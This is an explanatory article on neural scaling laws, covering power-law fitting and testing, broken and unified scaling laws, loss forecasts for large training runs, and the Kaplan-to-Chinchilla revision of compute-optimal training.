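Clauset and colleagues recommend estimating the exponent α by maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the observed data most probable. They choose the minimum size that brings the data and the fitted law closest together, since most real power laws hold only above some minimum. They then generate a thousand or more artificial data sets from the fitted law and count how many lie further from their own best fit than the real data do from theirs. If no more than 10% do, they reject the power law. Finally, they compare how probable the data are under the power law and under rival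 distributions.

They applied this method to 24 data sets that people had suspected of following a power law, including the populations of cities, the deaths in wars and the links to websites. The test ruled out a power law for seven of them and left 17. But passing the test did not exclude the rivals, and their overall ratings were less favourable:

| Support for a power law | Data sets |
|---|---|
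| Good, with no plausible rival | 1 (word frequencies in *Moby Dick*) |
| Moderate, with plausible rivals | 10 |
| Only with a cut-off at the largest sizes | 10 |
| None | 3 |

Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter took a harsher view in 2012. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Rah Power Laws*, they say that identifying a power law is usually not scientifically useful, because the data are insufficient and the mechanisms too poorly understood. They add that the "overwhelming majority" of the power laws examined had failed statistical testing. *Rah Power Laws* objects that the work they cite, by Clauset and colleagues, found less than moderate support for a power law in only three cases.

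Seventeen of the 24 data sets passed the main test, so the objection is correct that the failures were not an overwhelming majority. But more than three cases are a problem for forecasting, because a cut-off makes the largest events rarer than a pure power law implies, and those events often matter most. Clauset and colleagues warn that curves which agree throughout the data can give enormously different predictions for major earthquakes or meteor impacts.

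Only some of these lessons apply to neural scaling laws, which relate two measured quantities rather than describing how often something occurs. A straight line and a high R² are still weak evidence for a power law, and small samples still cannot rule out rival curves. The formula for α and the advice to have at least about 50 observations don't apply. The objection to fitting a histogram by least squares doesn't directly apply either, because it comes partly from bins that hold very few cases, whereas each point on a scaling curve is a separate measurement.

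Before using the test with artificial data on a scaling curve, researchers have to measure how much the loss varies at random, for example by training the same model several times from different random starting values. A power-law distribution determines how much random samples should vary, but a curve relating loss to compute does not determine the random variation in loss.

### Breaks in the slope

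Some scaling curves bend in ways that no floor can explain. They may steepen, or the error may even rise for a while as the model grows. Caballero, Gupta and their co-authors proposed a "smoothly broken" power law for such cases:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ)

The symbol ∏ means the product of the bracketed factors, one for each break. Well below a break at d₁, the first factor is close to 1 and the part of y above the floor a falls with exponent c₀. Well above d₁, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. The constant f₁ sets how gradual the change is, and a small value gives a sharp corner. A curve with one break has six constants, and each further break adds three.

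Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that a curve with enough breaks can match any smooth curve, so a close fit is not evidence for their formula. They therefore fitted it to the smaller values of x and scored its predictions at the larger ones. It beat four simpler formulas on 50 of 72 image-classification tasks and 15 of 20 language tasks. In one of their examples, it predicted performance at more than 100,000 times the largest scale used in the fit.

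The gains were uneven. For one network on the ImageNet image-recognition test, the typical error on a logarithmic scale fell from 0.127 with a floor alone to 0.007 with a break. For the five language models, breaks improved predictions by at most about 40% over a power law with a floor, and made the prediction for the smallest model worse. On some tasks from the Caltech101 image collection, even a plain power law predicted better than the broken one. These results suggest that anyone forecasting language-model loss should first make sure the formula has a floor.

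Most of the successful tests also had data from around the break. The authors trained a small network to add four-digit numbers and averaged more than a thousand runs for each size of training set. The curve steepened sharply at about 415 training examples, but they could extrapolate it accurately only with results from training sets of at least 720 examples. Even in a noiseless simulation, they needed results from sets of 415. They conclude that there is currently no way to predict a curve beyond a sharp break that lies far enough outside the data.

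The formula shows why. Suppose c₁ is 0.1 and the break is at ten times the largest measured x. A gradual break, with f₁ = 1, lowers the part of y above the floor by about 1% at that largest x, which careful measurements might detect. A sharper break, with f₁ = 0.1, lowers it by one part in a trillion. Engineers likewise could not tell from the trend in clock speeds when it would end.

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* models a simpler kind of bend as the sum of two power laws and a floor. The steeper term dominates at small scale and the shallower one at large scale. After the floor is subtracted, the curve can only flatten as compute grows, so it cannot represent the sudden improvement in the addition task.

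### Several inputs at once

The successor to the broken power law handles several inputs together, such as model size, the amount of data, the number of training steps and the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters). Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, build it from functions of the form

K = b · ∏ᵢ xᵢ^(−cᵢ₀) · ∏ⱼ (1 + (∏ᵢ xᵢ^(cᵢⱼ) / dⱼ)^(1/|fⱼ|))^(−fⱼ)

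Here i runs over the inputs and j over the breaks. Because each break depends on a product of powers of the inputs, enlarging the model can change the amount of data at which the slope changes. The full law combines sums of such functions, written here as Q and Q′:

y = a₀ + [(Q + (Q′ + 1/a₁)⁻¹)⁻¹ + 1/a₂]⁻¹

The constant a₀ is the floor. The reciprocals limit the error, because (1/u + 1/a)⁻¹ is close to u when u is small and never exceeds a. The term with Q′ represents overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. Further terms inside Q and Q′ account for settings such as a learning rate that is too high.

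The unified law gave the best extrapolations on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. One of the language tests used the training runs behind the 2022 Chinchilla scaling law, whose formula is the sum of a floor, a term for model size and a term for data. That simpler formula had a typical error of 1.7% on the held-out losses, compared with 0.4% for the unified law.

The paper also tests three simplified versions of the law, which can approximate the same curves if given enough breaks but usually extrapolated worse. Flexibility alone therefore doesn't explain the result, and the assumptions built into the full formula, such as the way it combines limits and overfitting, seem to have helped. The group that proposed the law also ran these tests, so the evidence would be stronger if other groups found the same on new training runs.

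More inputs do not solve the problem of unseen breaks. The 2026 paper tests the unified law on sparse parity, a task in which a network must learn to tell whether the number of ones in four hidden positions out of 40 is odd or even. The network shows no progress for the first few hundred training steps. The law predicted the rest of the curve only when some of the fitted points were close enough to each break, even in a simulation without noise.

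### How researchers report their fits

*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on how neural networks scale, 45 of which stated a quantified law. Only 28 of the 51 described their curve-fitting procedure, 19 provided analysis code, and 17 shared the underlying scores or model checkpoints. Fifteen did not explain how they counted parameters or compute.

Many of the papers did not report how many data points they used. The rest used between four and several hundred, and most of these used fewer than 50. Thirteen of the 51 papers report training models with more than 2 billion parameters, while most stayed below 1 billion. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far beyond the data, in orders of magnitude, a scaling law stays accurate, or on how wide a range the data should cover.

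These figures show that outsiders often can't check whether the authors made any of the errors described above, but they don't show that the laws are wrong. Li and colleagues also ran new fits for the survey and found that changes to the procedure altered the resulting law. They offer a checklist for reporting the formula, the training setup, how the data were collected and the fitting algorithm, including its starting values.

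### Checks on an extrapolation

The most direct check is to leave the largest runs out of the fit and predict them. In the floor example, a straight line fitted to the first three points misses them by at most 0.4%. At x = 1,000 it predicts 3.13, but the true value is 3.20. That error of 2.2% is about five times the largest error on the fitted points. Leaving out points at random would be a much weaker test, because most of them would lie between points kept in the fit.

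Researchers also need to test a formula on different runs from the ones they used to choose it, or it will look more accurate than it is. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* suggests choosing the number of breaks by setting aside the largest of the points available for fitting and seeing which number predicts them best. The points for the final test are larger still and play no part in that choice. A successful test supports the formula only over roughly the distance it covered, so correctly predicting a run ten times larger is little evidence that the formula will hold for one a million times larger.

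A residual plot shows the gap between each measurement and the fitted curve. In the floor example, the gaps at the four points are +0.65%, −0.65%, −0.65% and +0.65%. The measurements are above the fitted curve at both ends and below it in the middle, as they would be if the underlying trend flattened. If repeated runs differ by 0.1%, the bend is real, but if they differ by 1%, four points could easily show this pattern by chance.

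A prediction interval has to allow for the possibility that the formula is wrong. For the straight line in the example, the standard calculation gives a 95% prediction interval of 1.29 to 1.70 at x = one billion. The true value, 2.08, is far outside that interval because the calculation assumes the straight line is correct and covers only the scatter around it. Intervals can also be too narrow because of mistakes in the fitting, as happened with the original Chinchilla law. A researcher can improve the intervals by resampling whole training runs rather than checkpoints, and by reporting the spread of forecasts from every formula that passes the held-out test.

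*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most existing methods return a single best curve even though extrapolation is inherently uncertain. A Bayesian method instead starts with assumptions about how likely each curve is, called a prior, and updates them with the data, so its forecast is a range. That range can reflect the possibility of a sharp break beyond the data only if the prior includes such breaks. Since the measurements contain no trace of the break, the width of the range there depends almost entirely on how common the researcher assumed such breaks to be.

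## How neural scaling laws are measured and used to predict larger training runs

Most developers can afford to train their largest model only once, so they forecast its loss from much smaller models trained the same way. The forecast relies on the trend in loss continuing past the fitted range, and on the large run differing from the small ones only in scale.

### From small runs to a forecast

Researchers begin by fixing a training recipe. They use it to train models of several sizes and measure each model's loss on text kept out of training. They can work out the compute from the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D. Running a model on one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to change the parameters takes about another 4N. Training on D tokens therefore takes roughly

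C = 6ND

operations. For example, Marin's *About Delphi* describes a series of openly published language models, the largest of which has 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. The formula gives 9 × 10²² operations, close to Marin's stated budget of 10²³.

As training proceeds, a small model's loss falls first and then levels off, and a larger model's loss drops below it. Joining the lowest loss that any model reaches at each compute budget gives the compute-efficient frontier. In *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws*, Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2025) fit a line to such a frontier for small language models, using budgets between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations. They warn that the law varies with the range of compute and the training curves that researchers include.

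The fitted formula is usually a power law with a floor:

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

Here L∞ is the irreducible loss. To make a forecast, researchers fit the three constants and put the planned compute into the formula.

### The first measured curves

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu studied how the amount of training data affects a model's error. They cut each training set into subsets that spanned two to three orders of magnitude in size, with each subset about twice as large as the last. For every subset, they searched for the model size and settings that gave the lowest error. The experiments took about 50 years of processor time. In all four fields they tested, the error fell as a power of the amount of data.

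| Task | Exponent | Increase in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | −0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation | −0.128 | 220 times |
| Predicting text by character | −0.0936 | 1,600 times |
| Predicting text by word | −0.0656 | 39,000 times |

The last column follows from the exponents if the error has no floor. Existing theories had mostly predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, at which four times or twice the data, respectively, would halve the error. They were therefore no use for predicting how much data a real system would need.

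Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, extended the method to model size and compute. At OpenAI, they trained transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They found three power laws, each of which applies when the other inputs are not limiting the model:

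L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

In the third law, C is in petaflop-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The loss falls by 16% with ten times the parameters, 20% with ten times the data and 11% with ten times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues report that the relations hold over six orders of magnitude in parameters, more than two in data and eight in compute. When they counted the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, models of different depths fell on different curves, but leaving those parameters out put nearly all the models on one curve.

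None of the three formulas includes a minimum loss above zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss must eventually level off, and they noticed that their laws would contradict each other at large scale. Their rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens, which later researchers revised, made the data grow only slowly. With so little data, the loss could fall with compute at an exponent of only about 0.03 under the second law, but the third law predicted 0.050. The two curves crossed at about 10,000 petaflop-days and a loss of 1.7, though the compute estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. Kaplan and colleagues could therefore infer, without knowing the mechanism, that at least one law had to fail by that point.

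They described this limit as many orders of magnitude away. But OpenAI trained GPT-3, released the same year, with about 87,000 petaflop-hours of compute, according to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*. That is about 3,600 petaflop-days, or a third of the compute at which the curves crossed.

The same paper surveys published exponents for loss against compute and finds that nearly all are about 0.05 when the formula has no floor. For a formula with a floor, the paper gives an exponent of about 0.154 for the loss above it. The two exponents can describe much the same data.

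### Forecasts compared with results

The best-known forecast is of GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a power law with a floor to models that had each used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training started, without using any partial results. It measured the loss on its own code, which was not in the training data. Under Kaplan and colleagues' compute law, 10,000 times more compute lowers the loss by 37%, so an accurate forecast had to predict a large drop. OpenAI states that the curve predicted the final loss "with high accuracy" and shows this on a graph, but does not give the predicted or observed value in the text.

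Marin preregistered a prediction of its 25-billion-parameter model's final loss, based on runs with about 300 times less compute, and the published error was within 0.2%. Marin later made a forecast for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the predicted loss as 2.252. A summary published with the post reports that the actual loss was lower, which is better for users but still a forecasting error.

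Physicists have tried the method on models that analyse particle collisions. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to runs at ten compute budgets, then trained five larger models. It reports errors of at most 0.66%.

Other tests went less well. When developers run short of new text, they train on the same text several times, and the model learns less from each repetition. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a law that allows for repetition to models with 14 and 30 million parameters, then used it to predict results for larger models trained on up to 64 passes over their data. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted laws with and without a floor to the five smallest models in Pythia, a series of language models released in 2023, and used them to predict results for the three largest.

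| Forecast | Distance beyond the largest fitted run | Error in the loss | Large run finished before the fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | at least 10,000 times the compute | no figure given | no |
| 25-billion-parameter model (Marin) | about 300 times the compute | within 0.2% | no |
| Particle physics (*Predict before you train*) | up to 113 times the compute | 0.26% on average | no |
| Repeated data (*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*) | 2 to 20 times the parameters | typically about 8% | yes |
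| Pythia, no floor (*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*) | 2 to 9 times the parameters | about 22% on average | yes |
| Pythia, with a floor (*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*) | 2 to 9 times the parameters | 6% or 10% on average, depending on the data | yes |

The Pythia percentages are for LAMBADA, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The forecasts that extrapolated furthest are among the most accurate, so distance alone does not determine the error. Marin and the physicists planned their small runs for forecasting, while the Pythia test had only five model sizes to fit, covering 1.3 orders of magnitude.

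Because the loss falls slowly as compute grows, a small percentage error in the predicted loss can correspond to a much larger error in compute. With an exponent of 0.05, a 0.2% error in the loss is equivalent to misjudging the compute by about 4%, and an 8% error is equivalent to misjudging it almost fivefold.

Some published extrapolations test a scaling law less strictly than they appear to. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) extends a law from models with up to 32 billion parameters to a model with 72 billion. The predicted curve matches the larger model's results well, but the researchers had used that model to set two of the curve's constants.

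Developers often use small runs to choose between two data sets, then train one large model on the one that did better. *DataDecide* (2025) points out that an accurate forecast for that model doesn't show that they chose correctly, because nobody trained the large model on the other data set. If the two large models would have differed by 0.1%, even forecasts as accurate as Marin's couldn't show which data set was better.

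### What developers disclose

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, architecture, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. The horizontal axis of OpenAI's graph shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Outsiders can see that the last point lies on the curve, but they can't refit the curve or work out how much freedom OpenAI had in drawing it.

For Muse Spark, which it released in April 2026, Meta reported a different kind of result, a saving in compute. Meta says that it evaluated its new recipe by fitting a scaling law to a series of small models, and that the recipe reaches the same capabilities as its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. Fortune (2026) describes Muse Spark as the first step on a "scaling ladder", in which each generation validates the last before Meta trains a larger one. But Meta has not disclosed the model's parameter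 count, architecture, training data or methods, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Without a predicted and an observed loss, nobody outside Meta can tell how accurately the scaling law forecasts a large run.

Most published numerical forecasts therefore come from open projects and academic groups, whose largest runs are much smaller than those of the leading companies.

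### How the recipe changes the curve

Every part of the recipe can affect the constants in a scaling law. The tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, affects them because loss is measured per token. The text in Kaplan and colleagues' data set has about 1.4 tokens per word, so a model with a loss of 3.0 per token has a loss of about 4.2 per word. A tokeniser that kept every word whole would give a loss of about 4.2 per token for equally good predictions. Kaplan and colleagues therefore say that the large constants in their formulas have no fundamental meaning.

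Hestness and colleagues switched to the Adam optimiser for models that predict text one character at a time. This lowered the whole curve by about 5% and left the exponent almost the same. At that exponent, the gain was equivalent to using about 70% more data, although the Adam models needed 8 to 11 times as many parameters. They concluded that better methods shift the curve down without making it steeper.

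Later work suggests that this isn't always true. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) changed the pretraining data for particle-physics models. Adding simulations of hypothetical new particles lowered the final loss at every model size, with a greater benefit for larger models. This makes the curve steeper as well as lower, though some of the study's fits were poor. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) surveys more than 50 studies and finds larger differences between architectures. Standard transformers improve consistently with scale, some variants improve erratically, and one variant, ALBERT, shows a negative trend.

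The learning rate usually changes on a schedule during training. Kaplan and colleagues found that the choice of schedule hardly mattered for models trained until they stopped improving, but they listed as a caveat that they had not tried higher learning rates in shorter runs.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) tried to predict the loss for both good and bad choices of training settings, including the learning rate. Formulas that took these settings into account were more accurate than those based only on parameters and tokens, but none was as accurate as an ordinary scaling law is for the best settings. An ordinary scaling law describes well-tuned runs, so researchers have to tune the settings before they can measure it.

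Poor tuning of the small runs also distorts the forecast. When a straight line is fitted on logarithmic axes, the forecast is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the measured losses, and the smallest and largest runs have the largest weights. Suppose a researcher fits a line to four runs, each with ten times the compute of the last, and predicts the loss of a run with 100 times the compute of the largest. If poor settings make the largest run's loss 1% too high, the forecast rises by 1.3%. The same error in the smallest run lowers the forecast by 0.8%, because it makes the fitted line steeper.

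### Why larger runs can miss the curve

A bigger model may miss the loss that the curve predicts unless engineers adjust its training setup for its size. Each unit in a network adds up signals from the layer before it. If the starting weights are random and have a fixed typical size, the sum grows with the square root of the number of signals. A network 16 times wider then has sums about four times larger, and after many layers the numbers can grow out of control. Engineers have to shrink the starting weights as the network gets wider, and they need similar rules for the learning rate and for depth.

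Bugs can also stay hidden until a model is large. For example, a bug may leak a little information about the next token into the input. A small model may be unable to use it, so its loss looks normal. A larger model learns to rely on the leak and becomes useless for generating text, because the next token doesn't exist yet during generation.

The data and the optimiser can also become inadequate as scale increases. If a data set contains only simple patterns, a model has nothing more to learn once it has found them, and pure noise contains no patterns to learn at any scale. Web text seems to contain many increasingly rare patterns, which may be why the curves continue for so long. An optimiser that works on a small network may become unstable on a large one.

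Engineers can search for good settings on small models, but doing so on the largest is too expensive. OpenAI gives this as the main reason it wanted GPT-4's training to scale predictably. It developed its infrastructure and optimisation methods for that purpose, and they are part of the reason the curve was smooth.

### Comparison with Kepler's laws

Like Kepler's laws before Newton, neural scaling laws have no agreed explanation. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that it is hard to know when to trust them without a theory.

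"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" compares its laws with the ideal gas law, which is a closer match than Kepler's laws in one respect: researchers can experiment on models, much as a chemist can compress a gas. They can choose a model's size, train it, and repeat the run with one thing changed, so they have good evidence that adding parameters or data causes the loss to fall. Kepler could only observe six planets and had no way to move one to see whether its period changed.

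Kepler's third law is much more uniform than neural scaling laws. Its exponent is the same for the planets and for Jupiter's moons, and Newton's theory accounts for its constant. In neural scaling laws, the exponent varies between tasks and sometimes between training recipes. No accepted formula gives the constants for a new recipe, so developers who change the recipe have to fit the curve again.

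Engineers can also change training in response to the predicted curve, whereas astronomers' predictions don't affect the orbit of Mars. When their language models' error began to exceed the power law's prediction on larger subsets of the data, Hestness and colleagues took this as a sign of poor settings and searched for better ones. Larger batches and higher learning rates usually closed much of the gap. After tuning, the word models' error was on or just above the curve, and the researchers expected further tuning to close the remaining gap.

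The improvement was real, since tuning cannot lower a model's loss further than its recipe allows. But if researchers tune the runs above the line only until they reach it, the line partly reflects where the researchers stopped. They can also blame bad tuning for almost any run whose loss is too high, much as astronomers could explain Mercury's orbit by an unseen planet, Vulcan. Astronomers could search the sky for Vulcan, and researchers can retune a run to see whether its loss falls, but retuning is practical for small models and rarely for the largest.

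Forecasts registered in advance are better evidence, because the forecaster can't adjust the curve afterwards. Marin's recipe also sets the configuration for each compute budget, which leaves less room for tuning the large run until it matches the forecast. Companies have little reason to publish private forecasts that missed, so the successes they announce may make their forecasting look more accurate than it is. For that reason, Marin's 0.2% result is stronger evidence than OpenAI's graph, even though OpenAI extrapolated more than 30 times further.

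## The revision of compute-optimal training from Kaplan to Chinchilla

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, so doubling N halves the D that fits within the budget. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss. Researchers estimated it in 2020 and again in 2022, both times by fitting power laws to smaller runs, and got very different answers.

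Kaplan and colleagues found that the best number of parameters grows with compute, C, as C^0.73, so the number of training tokens grows as C^0.27. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that both grow roughly as C^0.5. With ten times the compute, a developer who followed Kaplan's rule would make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as much text. Under Hoffmann's rule, both would grow by a factor of 3.2. With a thousand times the compute, Kaplan's rule gives factors of 155 and 6.5, while Hoffmann's gives 32 for each.

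Developers had mostly used extra compute to make models larger. Hoffmann and colleagues list five of the largest models of the time, with 137 to 530 billion parameters. Four of the five were trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

### Three estimates of the best model size

Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the exponent in three ways.

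In one method, the Chinchilla researchers trained each model size for four different lengths of time. At 1,500 levels of compute, they noted which model had the lowest loss, then fitted a power law to the sizes of those models. In another, they fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations and trained models of many sizes on each. At each budget, loss falls and then rises as model size increases, because a small model has too few parameters and a large one is trained on too little text. They fitted a parabola to each budget's results to find the lowest point, then fitted a power law through the lowest points.

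The remaining method was to fit one formula to all the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

The best split follows from this formula. Replacing D with C/6N and finding the N that gives the lowest loss leads to the condition

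αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At that point, 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens would reduce the loss equally. Solving for N gives

N = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) · (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

The exponent of C depends only on the ratio of α to β. If the two are equal, it is exactly 0.5.

| Method | Exponent for N | Reported 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss at each level of compute | 0.50 | 0.488 to 0.502 |
| Valleys at fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.462 to 0.534 |
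| Two-variable formula | 0.46 | 0.454 to 0.455 |

With an exponent of 0.5, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every compute budget. The first two methods give a ratio of about 20.

### Dividing GPT-3's budget

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³, operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with N parameters takes 6N × 20N = 120N² operations. The same number of operations could therefore train a model with about 51 billion parameters on 1.02 trillion tokens. The table gives the losses that Hoffmann's formula predicts, using the constants before rounding (E = 1.6934, α = 0.3392, β = 0.2849).

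| | GPT-3 as trained | 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 51 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.02 trillion |
| Extra loss from limited parameters | 0.062 | 0.095 |
| Extra loss from limited text | 0.221 | 0.155 |
| Predicted loss | 1.976 | 1.944 |

For GPT-3, 1% more text would have lowered the predicted loss about three times as much as 1% more parameters.

GPT-3's ratio of 1.7 tokens per parameter is about a twelfth of the recommended one, yet its predicted loss is only 1.7% higher than at the recommended ratio with the same compute. Loss changes very little near the optimal split between parameters and tokens, so even a badly wrong split raises it only slightly. However, the same formula predicts that a model with 20 tokens per parameter could match GPT-3's loss with about 45% of its compute.

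OpenAI also made GPT-3 smaller than Kaplan's rule recommended. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, restate that rule as N = 1.3 billion × (C / (8.64 × 10¹⁹))^0.73. For GPT-3's compute budget, this gives up to 520 billion parameters, or somewhat fewer if the training run was not perfectly compute-efficient.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

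DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. For the same compute, the three methods estimated that the best size was between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The forecast was for a compute budget about 200 times the largest one at which they had plotted loss against model size.

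Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of documents. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6% correctly against Gopher's 60.0%, and did worse in only four subjects. It also takes a quarter of the compute to run.

The two models differed in more than size and data. Chinchilla had a better optimiser and a slightly different tokeniser, and its larger training set may have contained more of the test documents. Hoffmann and colleagues treat the two compute budgets as equal, although the formula 6ND gives Chinchilla about 17% more. They also ran a smaller, better-controlled comparison, training two models with 10²¹ operations each. One had 4.74 billion parameters, close to what Kaplan's rule gives for that budget, and the other had 2.80 billion, close to what their own rule gives. The smaller model finished with the lower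 loss.

These comparisons show that the larger models were too large, but they don't measure the exponent. A model with 50 or 100 billion parameters might have done about as well as Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only two comparable runs at that scale.

### Why the 2020 exponent was too high

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, which reduces the loss. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every run, long enough for about 131 billion tokens, and read off losses partway through. At that point a model has had little benefit from the falling learning rate, so its loss is higher than it would be under a schedule planned for a shorter run. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this made short runs look worse than they were and helped to push the exponent up. They showed that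 a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but they did not show that it changes the best model size.

Porian and colleagues tested the explanation with more than 900 training runs of models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. On two data sets, they reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected features of the set-up one after another.

| Set-up | Exponent (OpenWebText2) | Exponent (RefinedWeb) |
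|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan's set-up | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Last layer's compute included | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Warm-up shortened as well | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run as well | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Optimiser tuned for each size, with no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The last layer of a language model converts its internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out when they calculated compute. The omission hardly matters for a large model, but it leaves out about 90% of the operations in Porian's smallest models.

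Warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warm-up of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10 million parameters needs only 200 million tokens, so its training would end long before the warm-up did. The best runs at small compute budgets therefore used more tokens than they would have needed with a shorter warm-up. Because the best number of tokens was already too high at small budgets, it rose only slowly as budgets grew, and most of the extra compute appeared to be best used for adding parameters.

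The optimiser settings caused a similar problem. A batch is the text that a model processes between updates to its parameters. With about half a million tokens in every batch, the 10-million-parameter model would be updated only about 380 times. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, the learning rate and one other setting separately for each model size.

On RefinedWeb, including the last layer closes 38% of the gap between the reproduced and final exponents, and the warm-up and the tuning close about 31% each. On OpenWebText2 the shares are 48%, 28% and 25%. These shares would probably have been different if Porian and colleagues had made the corrections in another order. The decay schedule was not the main cause of the gap, since matching the decay to each run moves the exponent by only about 0.03 and the final set-up reaches 0.5 without decay. Decay did lower the loss, however.

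Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the discrepancy to counting alone. Kaplan and colleagues had also excluded the embedding, the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, from a model's size. Pearce and Song relate the total count to Kaplan's count by

total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

A model with 1 million parameters by Kaplan's count has 5.7 million in total, and one with 1 billion has 1.05 billion. From the first to the second, Kaplan's count grows 1,000 times but the total grows only 182 times. Kaplan's count also overstates the growth in compute, but by a smaller proportion, so the fitted exponent is too high.

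To measure the effect, they assumed Hoffmann's formula was correct, generated artificial training curves for models in Kaplan's size range, and analysed them using Kaplan's parameter count, which leaves out the embedding. The exponent was 0.74 with the published constants and 0.78 with later ones, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They then trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embedding.

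The two studies disagree about the size of the effect partly because they explain different numbers. Kaplan and colleagues first obtained 0.88 from their runs, then 0.73 after adjusting for batch size. Porian and colleagues began from the unadjusted figure. When they tuned the optimiser but kept the original counting and warm-up, they got 0.717, so by their account even the adjusted figure is partly due to the warm-up. Pearce and Song's simulation has no warm-up and includes models with as few as 790 parameters, almost all of them in the embedding. Both studies find that counting was the largest single cause and that learning-rate decay was a minor one.

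Neither the quality of the fit nor the loss curve revealed the mistake. In Porian's reproduction of Kaplan's set-up, the power law for model size had an R² of 0.998 on one data set and 0.999 on the other, no worse than for the corrected exponents. The curve of lowest loss against compute also looked almost the same before and after the corrections, because two errors nearly cancelled. Poor settings had raised the small models' losses, while uncounted operations had made their compute appear lower than it was. Leaving out the embedding had even made the 2020 curves more regular.

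### The replication of the two-variable fit

Hoffmann's two-variable formula also had an error. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the size, compute and loss of 245 training runs from the positions and colours of points in a published graph. They then refitted the formula without five outliers, which were runs trained on very little text.

| | Published (before rounding) | Refitted |
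|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Exponent for N | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Best split of GPT-3's budget | 31 billion parameters, 1.7 trillion tokens | 53 billion parameters, 1.0 trillion tokens |

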